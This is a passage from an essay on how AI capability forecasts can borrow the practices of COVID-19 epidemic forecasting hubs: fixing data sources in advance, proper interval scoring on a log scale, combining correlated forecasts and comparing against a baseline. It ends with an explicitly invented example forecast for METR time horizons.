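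Two more forecasts can be checked soon. Cotra forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026, again annualised, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The companies' accounts will be enough to settle the revenue forecast, but people could argue about Anthropic's for years because there is no agreed test for that level of ability.

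## Stating, combining and scoring the forecast

Epidemic forecasters decide how a forecast will be judged before the outcome is known, which avoids arguments about whether it came true. AI trend forecasters can copy most of their routine.

### What to fix in advance

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams in one format. Its main target was the number of COVID-19 deaths reported in a given state in a given week. The organisers announced that they would judge forecasts against Johns Hopkins University's counts, so nobody could later switch to a source that made their forecasts look better.

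*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes other rules worth copying. A team with several versions of a model had to say beforehand which one counted. Otherwise it could publish a fast version and a slow one and later point to whichever was closer. The Hub also kept every submission with its date. Teams had sent or changed 230 of the 3,555 evaluated submissions more than a day after the deadline, and they had to state publicly that they were correcting coding errors and had used no newer data.

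The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every way policy and behaviour might change, but most teams made assumptions about both. A condition such as "if no government imposes a pause" gives an AI forecaster an excuse for a miss, so the main forecast should include the chance of a pause. The forecaster can still hold the condition fixed in a scenario projection, as long as they label it as one.

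Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, also deposited their evaluation method in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. An AI forecaster can do this with a dated post, and should add which result would lead them to change their model. Writing down a threshold in advance makes it harder to overreact to one surprising result, as several AI forecasters have done, or to explain it away.

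### Scoring a range

A forecast with probabilities needs a score that rewards narrow ranges but punishes misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one that the Hub's evaluators use. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

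The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance costs 10 points. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for a time horizon that turns out to be 60 hours:

| Interval | Width | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 40 hours | 30 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 230 |
| 5 to 80 hours | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The wide interval scores better here, but the narrow one would have scored better for any outcome between 5.5 and 44.5 hours, so judging who forecasts better requires averaging scores over many outcomes.

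The multiplier 2/α means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one hour always adds one penalty point for the extra width, but it removes ten if the outcome is at or above the new top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%, which is where the top of an honest 80% interval belongs. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way proper.

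Teams forecasting deaths gave the Hub a median and 11 intervals of different widths. The weighted interval score multiplies each interval's score by α/2, then combines the results with the error of the median. If a forecast is a single number, the weighted score is the distance between that number and the outcome.

A common alternative scores a forecast only by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues (2021) scored the Hub's models this way in *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, and a model scored minus infinity if the outcome fell outside its stated range. The two methods can disagree, as Bracher and Ray's paper shows with two forecasts of hospital beds. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and the hospital needs 190 beds. The first gets the better probability-based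 score because its wider spread makes 190 slightly less improbable, but the second gets the better weighted interval score and would have led the hospital to prepare more beds.

### Why exponential quantities need a log scale

The same two intervals look different when the forecaster measures in doublings instead of hours. From 10 to 40 hours is two doublings, and 60 hours is 0.58 of a doubling above 40:

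| Interval | Width | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 40 hours | 2.0 | 10 × 0.58 = 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 to 80 hours | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The order is the same, but the narrow interval's score is now about twice the other's instead of three times.

Scoring in hours treats equal mistakes about growth unequally. If the horizon reaches 269 hours, a forecaster who expected one doubling fewer (135 hours) misses by 134 hours, while one who expected one doubling more (538 hours) misses by 269. In doublings, both miss by one. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error on a log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. A log score therefore tests the growth rate, which is what a trend forecaster is trying to predict.

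Scoring in hours also lets the largest outcomes dominate an average, just as the last few models dominated Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, overshooting a peak counted less against a forecasting model, missing the start of a new rise counted more, and the models' rankings changed. A hospital manager might still prefer the ordinary scale, because they have to plan for the actual number of beds needed.

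The forecaster should take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead rewards overconfidence. Bosse and colleagues simulated this with a true spread of 1.0, and a forecaster could get the best expected score by reporting a spread of 0.9.

### What the Forecast Hub evaluation found

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. They compared each model with a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths and based its range on past weekly changes. They also adjusted for some teams having forecast easier weeks and places than others. The Hub's ensemble combined all eligible forecasts, at first by averaging them and from late July 2020 by taking the median at each point of the distribution.

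| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, but it was hardly better than the best single model. Its advantage was reliability, since nobody knew in advance which model would be best. It made the most accurate forecast less often than any other model, yet it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Most of the models were overconfident, and nine did no better than the baseline.

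Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the 20-week error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. Much of the increase came from forecasts giving too little probability to a new surge. The baseline got worse faster, with its average score rising from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four. So the number of models that beat it rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four.

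The models did worst when the trend changed. They generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling, though the University of Texas model for Austin did the opposite during surges. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasters only on turning points, because that would reward anyone who constantly predicts dramatic changes.

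Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In its last published set, the actual counts in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval for every forecast from one to four weeks ahead.

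### Combining forecasts that share an assumption

An ensemble needs only a few members. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined models from the European version of the Hub into ensembles of every available size. Ensembles of three or four models achieved most of the improvement. Picking the models that had done best in the previous four weeks did not consistently improve the results. They recommend taking the plain median of about four to six forecasts.

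Averaging works because one forecaster's error partly cancels another's. If each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five forecasts with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to 45% of σ, the typical error of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five forecasts reduces it only to 92%, and averaging a thousand only to 89%. Combining correlated forecasts can still help a little, as *Accuracy in the prediction of disease epidemics* found for models of plant disease, but it can't remove an error that all the forecasts share.

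Variety among models may still matter, even though Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing mechanistic and statistical ones. Their pool contained no near-identical models, and models of different types can share an assumption. The tables in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* list compartmental, machine-learning and hybrid models that all assumed current restrictions would stay in place. If restrictions changed, the median of those models would be wrong too.

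AI forecasters have a similar problem with METR's time horizons. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and that various experts build their own forecasts on it. If ten forecasters extend METR's line, a flaw in the line affects all ten, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast would be. Before combining forecasts, it helps to write down the main data source and assumption behind each one and merge those that match. A more useful set might include one extension of METR's trend, one model based on computing power and research labour, and one trend from companies' internal work.

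Combining forecasts can also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval for a time horizon is 30 to 60 hours and another's is 120 to 240. Averaging the ends on a log scale gives 60 to 120 hours, a range that both forecasters consider unlikely. Mixing the two probability distributions equally gives an 80% interval of roughly 34 to 213 hours. The mixture is better when forecasters disagree this much, because it keeps both possibilities.

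### Is it worth beating a baseline?

Dozens of teams worked for a year and a half, and the best result had 39% less error than repeating last week's number. Deaths are also relatively easy to forecast, because many people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill and may already be in the case counts. The models did worst when the trend changed, which is when a health department most needs a forecast.

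This objection is right for cases beyond about two weeks. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that over two study periods the ensemble failed to beat the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. A health department would have done as well with last week's count and a range that reflected the actual uncertainty. Forecasts of deaths did improve on the baseline, but Cramer and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether anyone made better decisions.

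Scoring was still useful because it let the CDC see that its case forecasts were failing and withdraw them. By contrast, nobody knows how accurate most of the 386 models in Friedman and colleagues' review were.

The same test applies to AI capability, where the baseline is constant growth. A forecaster whose elaborate model can't beat that baseline should publish the baseline forecast instead.

### What AI forecasters lack

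The Hub's evaluators could score a model on up to 17,006 combinations of week, place and range. Neighbouring states often had surges together, so the outcomes weren't independent, but there were enough of them to reveal overconfidence. AI forecasters have far fewer outcomes to score, because they follow a single frontier rather than 50 states and METR publishes major updates months apart.

With so few outcomes, a good record can easily be luck. If a forecaster's "80%" intervals contain the outcome only half the time, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the next five outcomes will fall inside them. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain all five outcomes only 33% of the time.

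Forecasters can get more outcomes to score by predicting several measures, though results for the same few AI models will be closely related. There is more data on deployment than on capability, because the Census Bureau reports AI use every two weeks and breaks it down by industry. A project like the Forecast Hub would be feasible for deployment if the Bureau stopped changing its question about AI use.

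The closest existing counterpart for AI capability is the LEAP panel, which surveys experts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave in which panelists forecast METR's time horizon and re-answered a question from the first wave. Repeating a question shows how opinion changes, but it doesn't add outcomes for scoring the forecasts.

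AI also lacks a stable measure. Health departments sometimes changed what they counted as a COVID-19 death, but METR has to replace its tasks as they become too easy for new models. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* observes that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for much later AIs, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. A time horizon partly solves this by putting different tests on one scale, but the forecast still needs a rule for when the tasks change. Even then, if capability has no true scale, as Lewis argues, a forecast that scores well shows only that the forecaster predicted METR's number.

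### A template for an AI forecast

This example uses an invented forecaster and invented probabilities. It starts from the 27-hour horizon and 110-day doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Target | Longest 50% time horizon for any public AI model released by 30 June 2027 |
| Data source | METR's published estimates, as they stand on 30 September 2027, to allow time for testing |
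| Version | Version 1, 5 December 2026. Later versions get a new number and date, and this one stays online. |
| Conditions | None. The forecast includes a 10% chance that a pause of two months or more binds every leading company. |
| Baseline | Horizons keep doubling every 110 days, giving 109 hours. The 80% interval runs from half to twice that. |
| Forecast | Median 110 hours; 50% interval 75 to 165; 80% interval 50 to 270 |
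| Main assumptions | METR's recent trend continues, and AI's help with research may speed it up. Other forecasts from METR's trend are not independent support. |
| If the tasks change | Use METR's new estimate, and note how far the change moved models that METR tested on both sets |
| If METR gives only a minimum | Use the minimum as the outcome. Cancelling the forecast would hide undershoots. |
| What would change the model | The longest horizon for models released by 31 March 2027 is under 40 hours or over 95 on the November tasks. Move the doubling time halfway towards the one that result implies. |
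| Score | Interval score for the 80% interval, in doublings, next to the baseline's score |

The March thresholds correspond to doubling times, measured from November, of about 230 days and 72 days. Moving only halfway limits the error if the surprising result comes from a single badly measured model.

These are the scores for three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Forecast | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
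| 40 hours | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 120 hours | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 250 hours | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The forecast scores worse than the baseline if progress stays on trend, because its interval is 0.4 of a doubling wider. It scores better if the horizon lands well above or below the baseline's range.
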